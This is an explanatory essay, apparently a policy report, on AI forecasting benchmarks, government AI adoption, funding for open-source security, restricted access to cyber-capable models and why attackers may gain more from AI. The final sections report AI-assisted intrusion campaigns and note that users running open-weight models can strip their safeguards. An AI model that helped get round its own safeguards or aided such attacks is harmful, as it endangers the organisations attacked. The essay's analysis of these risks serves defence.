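where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire an 80% chance of lasting until June. If it lasts, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it collapses, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. A single forecast can be lucky, so researchers average over many.

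ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, now converts average Brier scores into a Brier Index, on which always guessing 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The formula is (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so an average Brier score of 0.04 becomes 80 and 0.16 becomes 60.

### AI against expert forecasters

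ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those of ordinary people and superforecasters, who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. In 2024 the leading models did only about as well as ordinary people, according to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024). By October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

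*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In later figures from *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), superforecasters had a Brier Index of 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. General-purpose models without special tuning scored just over 61.

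Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, asks several models for forecasts and has another model analyse their reasoning. It was the first named system to score higher than the superforecasters on ForecastBench's "market questions", which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. The benchmark's other questions come from regularly updated data such as share prices, where a computer has an obvious advantage. But the superforecasters' score on market questions is based on only 57 resolved questions, according to *The copier line*.

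Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but two of its objections are serious. The superforecasters made their ForecastBench predictions in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. The institute has to adjust statistically for differences between those questions and today's, and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

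The other objection is that AI may be copying market prices. ForecastBench showed models the current market price for some questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 entrants did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably did better. Where a busy prediction market exists, an official could therefore do about as well by looking up its price. AI forecasts are more useful for the many questions that no market covers.

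Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of old human forecasts. Its professional forecasters, called Pros, answer the same new questions as the AI bots, and the bots can't see their answers. The table shows how a team of the best bots did against a team of Pros, where a negative score means that the Pros were ahead:

| Season | Bots' average score against Pros |
|---|---|
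| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These scores use logarithms instead of the Brier formula. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score about −20 if they gave the correct answer a probability of 57% when the Pros gave it 70%. They would score −0.26 if they gave it 69.8%.

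Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, compared with nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so choosing good bots mattered more than having many.

AI systems have also done well in a more open contest, the summer Metaculus Cup. In August, before the contest had finished, they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with one of the competing companies and cautions that such results are less rigorous than a direct comparison.

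The best AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans on questions whose answers become known within a few months. That is good enough to be useful because AI is much cheaper. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A ministry could ask an AI hundreds of questions every morning and pass the ones whose answers had changed to human experts.

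### Forecasts that remain hard

A forecaster's average score is a poor measure of how well they predict rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a severe pandemic next year is 1%. Over many such years, a forecaster who says 1% would average a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says a pandemic is impossible would average 0.0100. Nobody could tell the two apart from their records, but the second would never recommend buying masks to prepare for a pandemic.

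Governments also need to know what would happen under each policy, such as how many people would fall ill if they closed schools. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions like this, and Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary forecasting questions.

A correct answer can still mislead about cause and effect. For example, cities that close their schools may have more cases than cities that don't, because they closed them in response to a bad outbreak. To test whether AI can tell causation from correlation, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Unlike a government studying its own history, researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

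Anyone planning to harden society before superintelligence needs forecasts of AI progress, but these forecasts are especially poor. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year. Alexander lists this among the cases where forecasters underestimated AI. A 5% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 when the event happens.

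In a crisis, a forecaster also has to revise its forecasts at the right speed. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research which found that language models usually revise their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrives. An official who asks an AI about an outbreak every day should therefore compare its answers with those from a new session of the same AI that is given all the evidence at once.

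### Time saved in government offices

Most civil servants who use AI use it for paperwork. From October 2024 to March 2025, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gave 3,549 office staff Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in programs such as Word and Outlook. DWP (2026) estimated that Copilot saved users an average of 19 minutes a day. If every user saved that much, the total would equal the work of about 150 full-time staff.

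In an earlier trial, 20,000 civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, but there was no comparison group. DWP's estimate is more credible because it compared Copilot users with similar staff who didn't have the tool. Still, both figures are self-reported, and DWP's volunteers may have been unusually keen on AI. In a separate trial across 50 public bodies, programmers reported saving 56 minutes a day with AI coding assistants, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

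*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, counted more of the time lost through using Copilot. It treated time as lost if staff didn't use what Copilot produced, or did a task only because they had Copilot. On that basis, Copilot saved staff 1.3 hours on each document drafted, but lost them about half an hour on each image and slightly more on each attempt at scheduling.

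The department also watched a few people do the same tasks with and without Copilot, and scored their accuracy from 1 to 5:

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
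| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Only eleven people took part in these sessions, so one person's skill could have changed a whole row. AI has also improved a lot since 2024. The slides are still a useful warning, because a manager who measured only speed would have called them a success.

Neither department showed that Copilot led to better or faster decisions. Business and Trade found no robust evidence of higher productivity, though it had collected little data on this. If a proposal waits two weeks for a committee, writing it an hour faster barely affects when the government acts. Staff in legal and policy jobs, who are closest to those decisions, found Copilot less suitable for their work.

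### Why governments adopt AI slowly

The US government is falling behind the private sector in its use of AI, according to *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought warns that a widening gap would leave the government unable to respond to the gravest threats from AI. It names procurement, pay and security rules among the barriers to adoption.

Each of these rules has a purpose, but together they are a poor fit for a technology that changes every few months. Cloud services need a security approval before agencies can use them, and classified networks have further requirements. If an agency takes 18 months to choose, approve and install a model, the model will be well out of date by the time the agency can use it. The ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and AI companies can pay several times as much.

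An agency could shorten the wait by approving a system for testing and replacing models, instead of each model separately. It would still need staff who can tell whether a new model is better. It should also rehearse a rapid expansion, since a government that has put off using AI may try to introduce it everywhere during an emergency, when nobody has time to test it. Experts who already have security clearance could be on call to help with the expansion.

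Government adoption of AI has sped up since Forethought wrote, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that a few large agencies account for most of it. A small agency that inspects dams or food may therefore have little help from AI even if the total number of government AI projects is large.

### Tools for agreement and collective judgement

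Some dangers require governments to act together, and supporters of hardening have also proposed AI tools to help them do so, including an AI negotiator. Two governments would each tell it in confidence what they want and what they could accept, and it would search for a deal that both prefer to no deal. A negotiation over ten issues with three options each has 59,049 possible deals, far more than human diplomats could discuss.

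Another proposal is to use AI as a treaty inspector. Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of their AI training runs, but neither will let foreign inspectors read its computer records. An AI could examine the records inside a sealed system and report only whether the country had kept to the limit. Both sides would first have to verify that nobody had tampered with the AI or fed it false records, which may be as hard as the original problem.

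Tools for collective judgement would check facts, rate sources by how reliable they have been, and help groups find common ground. There is some experimental evidence that AI can help groups find common ground. Tessler and colleagues (2024) had an AI write statements meant to win the support of groups of British people who disagreed about political questions. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But the participants were private citizens discussing policy, and a government negotiating over weapons has more reason to deceive the mediator.

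Anyone can start on these tools without waiting for an international agreement. Useful early steps include collecting examples of past decisions that went wrong, building tests that reward good advice, and setting aside computing power for the work. Starting even a few months sooner could matter if it means a verification tool is ready before the technology that a treaty is meant to limit.

### Using AI in an emergency

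Rescue teams have used AI to decide where to look. After the earthquakes in Turkey and Syria in February 2023, a system called xView2 compared before-and-after satellite pictures and marked the buildings that seemed damaged. This helped search teams find damaged areas they hadn't known about. But the pictures came from above, so the system could miss a building whose walls had collapsed under an intact roof.

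Togo used machine learning to distribute emergency cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government had no complete register of poor households, so researchers trained a model on satellite images, mobile phone records and a survey to predict who was poorest. Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that the model wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer poor people than the government's alternative, which was to choose recipients by region, but 9–35% more than methods that require a complete register. People without a phone also risked being left out.

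In both cases AI provided information where officials had little, and people could check some of the results on the ground. Combining reports is riskier when an official acts on the result before anyone checks it, and when nobody can undo the action.

The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November.

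Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

Palantir's denial and the press reports could both be true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed that entry as designed. If people gave warnings that others ignored, better detection alone would not have prevented the strike. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot say how much AI contributed.

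Checking the targets was possible even at the campaign's speed. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours to check, or about 21 people on duty at any time over 24 hours. A crisis system can show the age of every piece of information and hold back a target or an evacuation order until somebody has confirmed it with a recent source. Whoever checks must have the authority to stop the action.

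### Dependence, deference and concentrated power

A government that relies on one supplier can lose many services at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals, airlines and emergency call centres. If every ministry used the same AI model, they could also all make the same mistake, which would be harder to notice than a crash. A reader commenting on *The AI Adoption Gap* criticised Forethought for saying too little about such dependence. Keeping a second supplier helps, provided staff regularly practise switching to it.

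Officials may also trust a computer over a person who is telling the truth. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, after faulty accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Wrong answers from a language model are harder to doubt than Horizon's numbers, because the model can also write a fluent explanation for them, and a superintelligence might be far more persuasive.

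Harford adds that even if an AI's forecasts are accurate, officials who rely on them lose the benefits of making their own. Making a forecast together forces experts and decision-makers to think through what could happen, and he cites research suggesting that taking part in forecasting tournaments reduces political polarisation. Officials can keep some of these benefits by writing down their own forecast before they see the AI's.

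Better tools can also be misused. An AI that finds common ground between opponents could help a small group work out which opponents to buy off, and an AI that monitors weapons laboratories could monitor journalists. A government could use an automated system to make threats that it can't withdraw. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties therefore need access to tools about as good as the government's, and outsiders need to be able to inspect how the government uses its tools.

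### Testing whether judgement has improved

To test whether AI helps its staff, a ministry could choose at random which teams use it for a set of real decisions, and have every team record its forecasts in advance. Asking staff for their opinion isn't enough. The ministry should also score simple forecasts for comparison, such as that nothing will change. Tests on past events are less reliable because the outcome may be in a model's training data, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites evidence that telling a model to act as if it hadn't seen the outcome doesn't solve the problem.

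Such a trial needs many forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared bots with Pro forecasters on 99 questions and could measure the difference only to within about 3.6 points. Measuring it to within one point would take about 1,300 questions. A single ministry may need years to collect that many, so several ministries should pool their results.

Exercises can give answers sooner. Organisers could hide errors in an AI-written briefing, such as an old map or a false casualty figure, and count how many the officials notice. Suppose that teams working without AI catch 14 of 20 errors and teams with AI catch 8. The AI would then be making officials less careful, even if they finish in half the time. The organisers should also have someone raise a correct objection and see whether it reaches the person in charge.

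The ministry should also measure the time from the first warning to the first useful action, since producing a memo faster may change nothing. It should run at least one exercise a year with the AI switched off. If the teams can no longer produce a casualty estimate or a list of open hospitals by themselves, the ministry has replaced a slow process with one that an attacker can stop completely by disabling the AI.

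## Who pays and who owns the tools

Many of these defences cost far less than the damage they could prevent, yet few people have a reason to pay for them. Hardening is largely a public good, meaning people benefit whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's.

Suppose a patch costs $100,000 to write and test, and saves each of 10,000 users $50. The users save $500,000 in total, so society gains $400,000, but no single user would spend $100,000 to save $50. They could split the bill at $10 each, but every user does better by letting the others pay. And if finding the users and collecting their shares costs more than $40 per user, the gain disappears.

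A large user, however, might pay for the patch by itself. A company that owned 2,500 of the 10,000 computers would save $125,000. A software vendor can also recover the cost by charging each customer $10 more. The shortage of money is worst when the benefits are split among many small users and nobody sells the software.

The same problem affects health. An air filter mostly protects the people in the building, so the owner has some reason to buy it. A city that detects a new virus in its sewage helps the whole world but pays for all the sequencing itself. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) argues that some valuable scientific datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund them.

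### Why volunteer maintainers are the extreme case

Volunteers who maintain open-source software often don't know who uses it, and they can't charge for the patches they write. Security also involves jobs that few of them signed up for, such as sorting reports and planning announcements. Zemlin (2026) runs the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, he says security work has historically been "a thankless task".

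Before researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, although much of the web depended on it. Afterwards, 13 companies pledged $3.9 million over three years to OpenSSL and similar projects. The pledges came to less than 1% of the $500 million that Bradley and Sastry give as the minimum cost of Heartbleed.

A lack of support can also give attackers a way in. Someone spent about two years helping the overstretched volunteer who maintained xz Utils, a compression tool in most Linux systems. The helper gained permission to publish new versions, then hid a backdoor in the software. A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor by chance in March 2024, before it had reached most systems.

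### What each source of money pays for

| Source | Pays well for | Pays badly for |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' credits | Scanning code and drafting patches | People's time, and anything after the credits run out |
| Companies' cash gifts | Security staff at open-source foundations | Small projects that no foundation supports |
| Philanthropy | Research and new organisations | Upkeep that continues for decades |
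| Government programmes | Services that nobody can sell, such as disease monitoring | Urgent work, and benefits that go to other countries |
| Advance purchase commitments | Products that a buyer can count and test | Research that may fail, and routine maintenance |
| Liability | Security of products whose seller can afford compensation | Free software, and disasters that cost more than the seller owns |

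**Credits and gifts.** Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for its models when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026. It also gave $4 million in cash. Zemlin reports that $2.5 million of this went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Microsoft and Google started Alpha-Omega in 2022 with $5 million. The fund pays for security staff at open-source foundations, among other things.

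In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The credits cover patching, automation and attempts to make projects resistant to whole classes of attack.

The $4 million in cash looks small beside the work the scans have created. In November, maintainers still had to patch nearly 4,500 flaws that Anthropic had reported. At Bradley and Sastry's estimate of $3,000 per repair, fixing them would cost about $13 million. Credits can reduce that cost by paying for AI to draft the patches, but they don't pay maintainers to check them.

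Credits can also leave a project with a bill it can't afford when they run out. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens. A project whose scans used 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens a month would pay $1,200 a month, or $14,400 a year, which is seven times what OpenSSL once received in yearly donations.

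On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion for subsidised access to its security models, training and technical support. OpenAI wants defenders to use it within six months, starting in the United States with water systems, electricity operators, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. The credits and subsidies cost OpenAI less than their face value, especially if it has spare computing capacity. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying doesn't guarantee money or access.

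If OpenAI divided $1 billion evenly among the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States, each would get about $11,000. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that Anthropic's programme for state, local, tribal and territorial governments is worth up to $15 million, which would be about $170 for each local government. Both companies therefore have to choose whom to help.

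Essential services have long lacked staff and time as well as money, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). A water company with one computer technician can't do much with a list of 200 security flaws. OpenAI is therefore working with MS-ISAC, an organisation through which American public bodies share warnings about cyberattacks, to test a programme of training and hands-on help.

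**Philanthropy.** The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest pledge. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and AI resilience, but by December it hadn't announced how quickly it would spend the money (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits*, 2025). In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion in grants (Beaty, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, 2026).

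Zaremba, who leads the Foundation's resilience work, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that he expects the Foundation to invest more than $1 billion over the next year across several programmes. At $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to spend the whole $25 billion pledge. Resilience grants worth more than $130 million, about 0.5% of the pledge, were close to final when he wrote. The resilience programme covers the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people as well as hardening. One known grant for hardening is the $17.2 million for SecureBio's early-warning system.

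Smaller donors can fund work that companies neglect. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations started in 2023 with more than $10 million, supports a California Institute of Technology project to detect dangerous proteins that imitate known ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. But donors usually pay for projects with an end date, while a software library needs maintenance for as long as people use it.

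Another method lets small donations steer a large donor's money. Under quadratic funding, which Buterin helped to invent, a project receives

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. If 320 users gave $1 each to the $100,000 patch, the formula would set the total at 320², or $102,400, and the donor would add $102,080. If one person gave the whole $320, the donor would add nothing. The formula therefore rewards projects that help many people a little. But one person with 320 fake accounts could claim the same money, and few users have heard of the obscure libraries that need it most.

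**Governments.** Taxes avoid the free-rider problem because everyone has to contribute. In 2021 the US Congress set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund had invested about €23 million in some 60 open-source projects by late 2024. But governments can lose political support for funding a project that is still needed. The US federal government stopped funding MS-ISAC in September 2025, a year before OpenAI announced its project with the organisation. A patch or an early warning also helps people in other countries, but national governments have little reason to count that benefit.

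**Advance purchase commitments.** In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of their COVID-19 vaccine if the regulator authorised it. The promise gave the companies a reason to build capacity early, and taxpayers would have owed nothing for that order if the vaccine had failed. A government could make a similar promise for respirators. Software is harder, because a buyer can't pay by the number of attacks a patch prevents when nobody can count them. If the buyer paid for each accepted patch instead, developers could split one repair into five.

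**Liability.** In the example of the $100,000 patch, a vendor that had to compensate its customers for their $500,000 in losses would save money by fixing the flaw. From 9 December 2026, European Union rules treat software as a product, so people can claim compensation for certain kinds of harm from defective programs. The rules exempt free open-source software developed outside a business. Making its volunteer developers liable would probably drive many of them away. Liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, as when a company worth $50 million causes a $5 billion disaster.

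### Reserving AI labour for defence

AI companies could also set aside a share of their models' work. When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, none had said how much of its AI or human labour it would set aside. The companies' plans are mainly about AI safety, so even a large share might leave little for software, health or government.

Cotra fears that a company whose AI could do the work of 100,000 very capable people might assign only 100 of those 100,000 to safety. They could do more safety work than the company's human staff ever had, but they would be only 0.1% of the total, and most of the rest would be making AI more powerful.

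Her interviewer, Wiblin, suggested that companies could agree to use 50% of their computing power for safety, so that none would fall behind. Cotra thought such a contract would probably conflict with competition law. A government could require this instead, but it would have to define safety research and send in auditors who could recognise it. She doubted that regulators have enough technical knowledge to do this now. A company could take work that makes its models more reliable, and therefore more profitable, and relabel it as safety research.

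A company may not keep a commitment even if it publishes a figure. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team doing this research, *Fortune* cited unnamed sources who said the team had never received that much.

Cotra would prefer companies to increase the share gradually, because large organisations struggle to change direction suddenly. She also wants honest reports on how much human labour, internal AI use and fine-tuning goes to safety and how much goes to making AI more capable. For hardening, counting the computing a company gives to outside defenders might be simpler. OpenAI made a commitment of this kind, worth $1 billion, after Cotra's interview. But it's a sum rather than a share, so OpenAI could keep the promise while spending a hundred times as much on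 making its models more capable.

Foundations may have to change their spending too. Cotra said that over 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. She thought most of it might need to go to computing time within a few years, because AI could do the work better than most of the people Open Philanthropy funds. She suggested tracking spending on computing separately and regularly testing which kinds of work AI can take over. For open-source patches, though, paying maintainers would still help more than paying for computing.

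Even a rich foundation might be unable to buy the AI models and computing it needs. The leading company could keep its best model to itself, or computing could become too expensive because the company would rather use it to train the next model. Cotra suggested that foundations buy shares in chip makers, whose value should rise along with the price of computing. Foundations could also own chips, rent them out in normal times and use them for defence in an emergency, but they would still need a company's permission to run its latest model on those chips.

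Foundations are also slow to approve large sums. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually had to persuade two to four levels of management to approve a grant. Cotra thought a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour would need a different process. A foundation could decide in advance which evidence would trigger the purchase and who could approve it.

### Who gets the strongest models

Whoever controls the tools can decide which defences come first. Restricted access gives chosen defenders a head start. Glasswing began with about 50 partners. In June, more than 200 companies and governments had access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to be included.

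The June expansion covered 15 countries, and the new members included Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries*. Most countries had no member. Axios says selective access lets AI companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone. The companies therefore profit from the rules they write, though their safety argument could still be right.

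In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its single level of special access with three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
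| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers can apply for the lowest level with an identity document and a paid plan. Nobody needs approval to check ordinary code or patch known flaws with Anthropic's public models. The higher levels have stricter requirements. For example, a small security firm that lacks certain credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers.

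The US government takes part in every review for the highest level of access, so a foreign electricity company that needs it depends on Washington as well as Anthropic. An earlier version of Anthropic's page says the company also considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. A hospital could therefore be denied access because of its government's behaviour rather than its own. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion.

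OpenAI has a similar system. Daybreak Blue offers its mainline models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models to approved organisations. OpenAI also restricts a biology model to vetted developers and US government partners, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. If a few American companies control the best tools for both cybersecurity and biodefence, they and their government gain power over everyone who relies on those tools.

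### What open release would change

Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 avoid this dependence. A hospital in a poor country can run one on its own computers without asking permission, and no company can switch it off, but criminals can run one in the same way.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) accepts that open models help research and spread useful tools, but stresses that nobody can recall a model after its release. Users who retrain a model can weaken its safeguards, even by accident. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people in China allegedly used its models for military purposes.

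One proposal is to release each model only as openly as its developer can show to be safe. This would keep weaker models open while restricting those that could help with serious attacks. But the proposal needs wide agreement to work, because any developer that ignored the standard could publish a model that others had judged too dangerous to release.

Defenders can also share an AI's results without sharing the AI. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to misuse the model. Small organisations could get protection this way without passing a long review, but the company running the model would still choose which problems to work on.

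### Can decentralised defence enforce itself?

Buterin's worry about protectors who never give up control applies to these access programmes. A town that owns its air filters and can inspect its software doesn't have to trust a company to keep protecting it.

Critics object that d/acc has no way to enforce itself. It relies on people choosing to build protective technology and approving of others who do. If an offensive tool earns ten times as much as a protective one, somebody will probably build it. Even if today's supporters keep to the principle, later generations may face incentives that make it harder to follow. Markets, by contrast, have lasted for centuries partly because participants usually gain from them.

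Decentralised use of a tool doesn't guarantee decentralised production. A large group can build anything a small group can, and more. A village can run on solar panels but can't manufacture them, and a hospital with an open-weight model still depends on a large developer to train the next one.

Buterin's proposals for liability and emergency limits on computing power would provide some enforcement, but imposing them would require a state with some of the central power he distrusts. Grants and purchase commitments need less control over what people build because they make protective work profitable, but they can't stop someone from building an offensive tool.

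## Why attackers may gain more from the same AI

An open-weight model gives attackers and defenders the same tool, but attackers may gain more from it, for several reasons. The attacks of autumn 2026 are a first test of those reasons.

### An attacker needs only one flaw

If a defender fixes 49 of 50 flaws, an attacker can still use the last one. That flaw may be outside the victim's own systems. In October 2026 the ransomware group n0n broke into a company that provides computer services to the shipping industry, and from there reached more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies, according to *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026). Criminals did this before AI agents existed, as in 2021, when an attack through the software company Kaseya reached up to 1,500 businesses.

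However, one flaw is rarely enough for a whole attack. Once inside, an intruder usually has to gain more permissions, find something valuable and copy it without being noticed. The defender only needs to catch the intruder at one of these steps. If an attack takes five steps and the defender has a 20% chance of catching the intruder at each one, about 33% of attacks succeed.

Long attacks are still difficult for AI. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model. But AI can make attacks too fast for people to stop. An intruder might set off an alarm at midnight and finish by three,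 when nobody will read the alarm until eight.

### A patch shows where the flaw was

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw, then use it against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. Suppose this takes them 20 days and a typical organisation needs 43 days to install the patch, as in Verizon's study. Attackers then have 23 days to use the flaw. If AI cuts their work to one day and installation still takes 43, they have 42 days.

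Defenders can have two days or less to install a fix before attacks begin, as happened with PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. On 21 October its developers fixed two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). By 23 October attackers were already using PHP2Shell, Cimpanu reported. One attacker, who had AI assistance and is suspected of links to China, took full control of 25 servers and got into a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). The attacker might have succeeded without AI.

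Keeping patches secret would not solve the problem, because attackers can learn about flaws in other ways. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the PHP2Shell patches, and that the developers were still preparing the official patch almost four weeks later, on 19 November.

A company that runs its software on its own servers can avoid much of this risk by patching every server before it tells anyone about the flaw. The risk is greatest for software that thousands of separate owners have to update.

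### Attackers need nobody's permission

A criminal can download a new model and use it the same day. A hospital that wants to defend itself with the same model may have to find the money, check the privacy rules, test the model and train its staff. If that takes six months, the criminal has a six-month lead even though both had access from the start.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so AI agents that criminals run privately could help them with many tasks at once. But some attackers, like defenders, have to spend time supervising their AI. In one campaign, ransomware criminals targeted an estimated 62 organisations with AI agents whose work people had to approve, according to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026).

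Not every hospital has to adopt AI itself. If Microsoft uses AI to fix Windows, its customers benefit without buying or testing the model, although they still have to install the updates. Delays are worst for organisations that run old or unusual systems and have no large supplier to fix them.

### Attackers can tolerate more errors

Attackers can use an unreliable AI sooner than defenders can. An attack that works on only 1% of 1,000 companies still gives the attacker ten victims, and the 990 failures do the attacker very little harm. But if a defender's automatic update breaks the computers at 1% of 1,000 hospitals, it causes ten emergencies.

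One campaign in October seems to have relied on this. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that used AI agents to target the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. The group made about 2,900 login attempts a minute and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours, according to Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026), an AI-written summary that nobody read before publication. At that rate the group could make about 522,000 attempts in three hours, so it could succeed even if nearly all of them failed.

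Failures can still hurt an attacker. Thousands of failed logins can trigger an alarm, and a spy who wants one particular target can't move on to the next. Defenders can also tolerate errors while looking for flaws, since a false alarm may take only an hour of an engineer's time, but they have to be much more careful when they install a patch.

### Safeguards can block honest defenders

Defenders often have to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. AI companies can't easily distinguish this from preparing an attack, so safeguards against misuse may block both. The defender has to apply for special access, while the attacker can use an open-weight model. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) pointed out when it tested GLM-5.2. However, *when guardrails go wrong* cites the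 July attack on Hugging Face as an example of how open-weight models make cyber defence easier.

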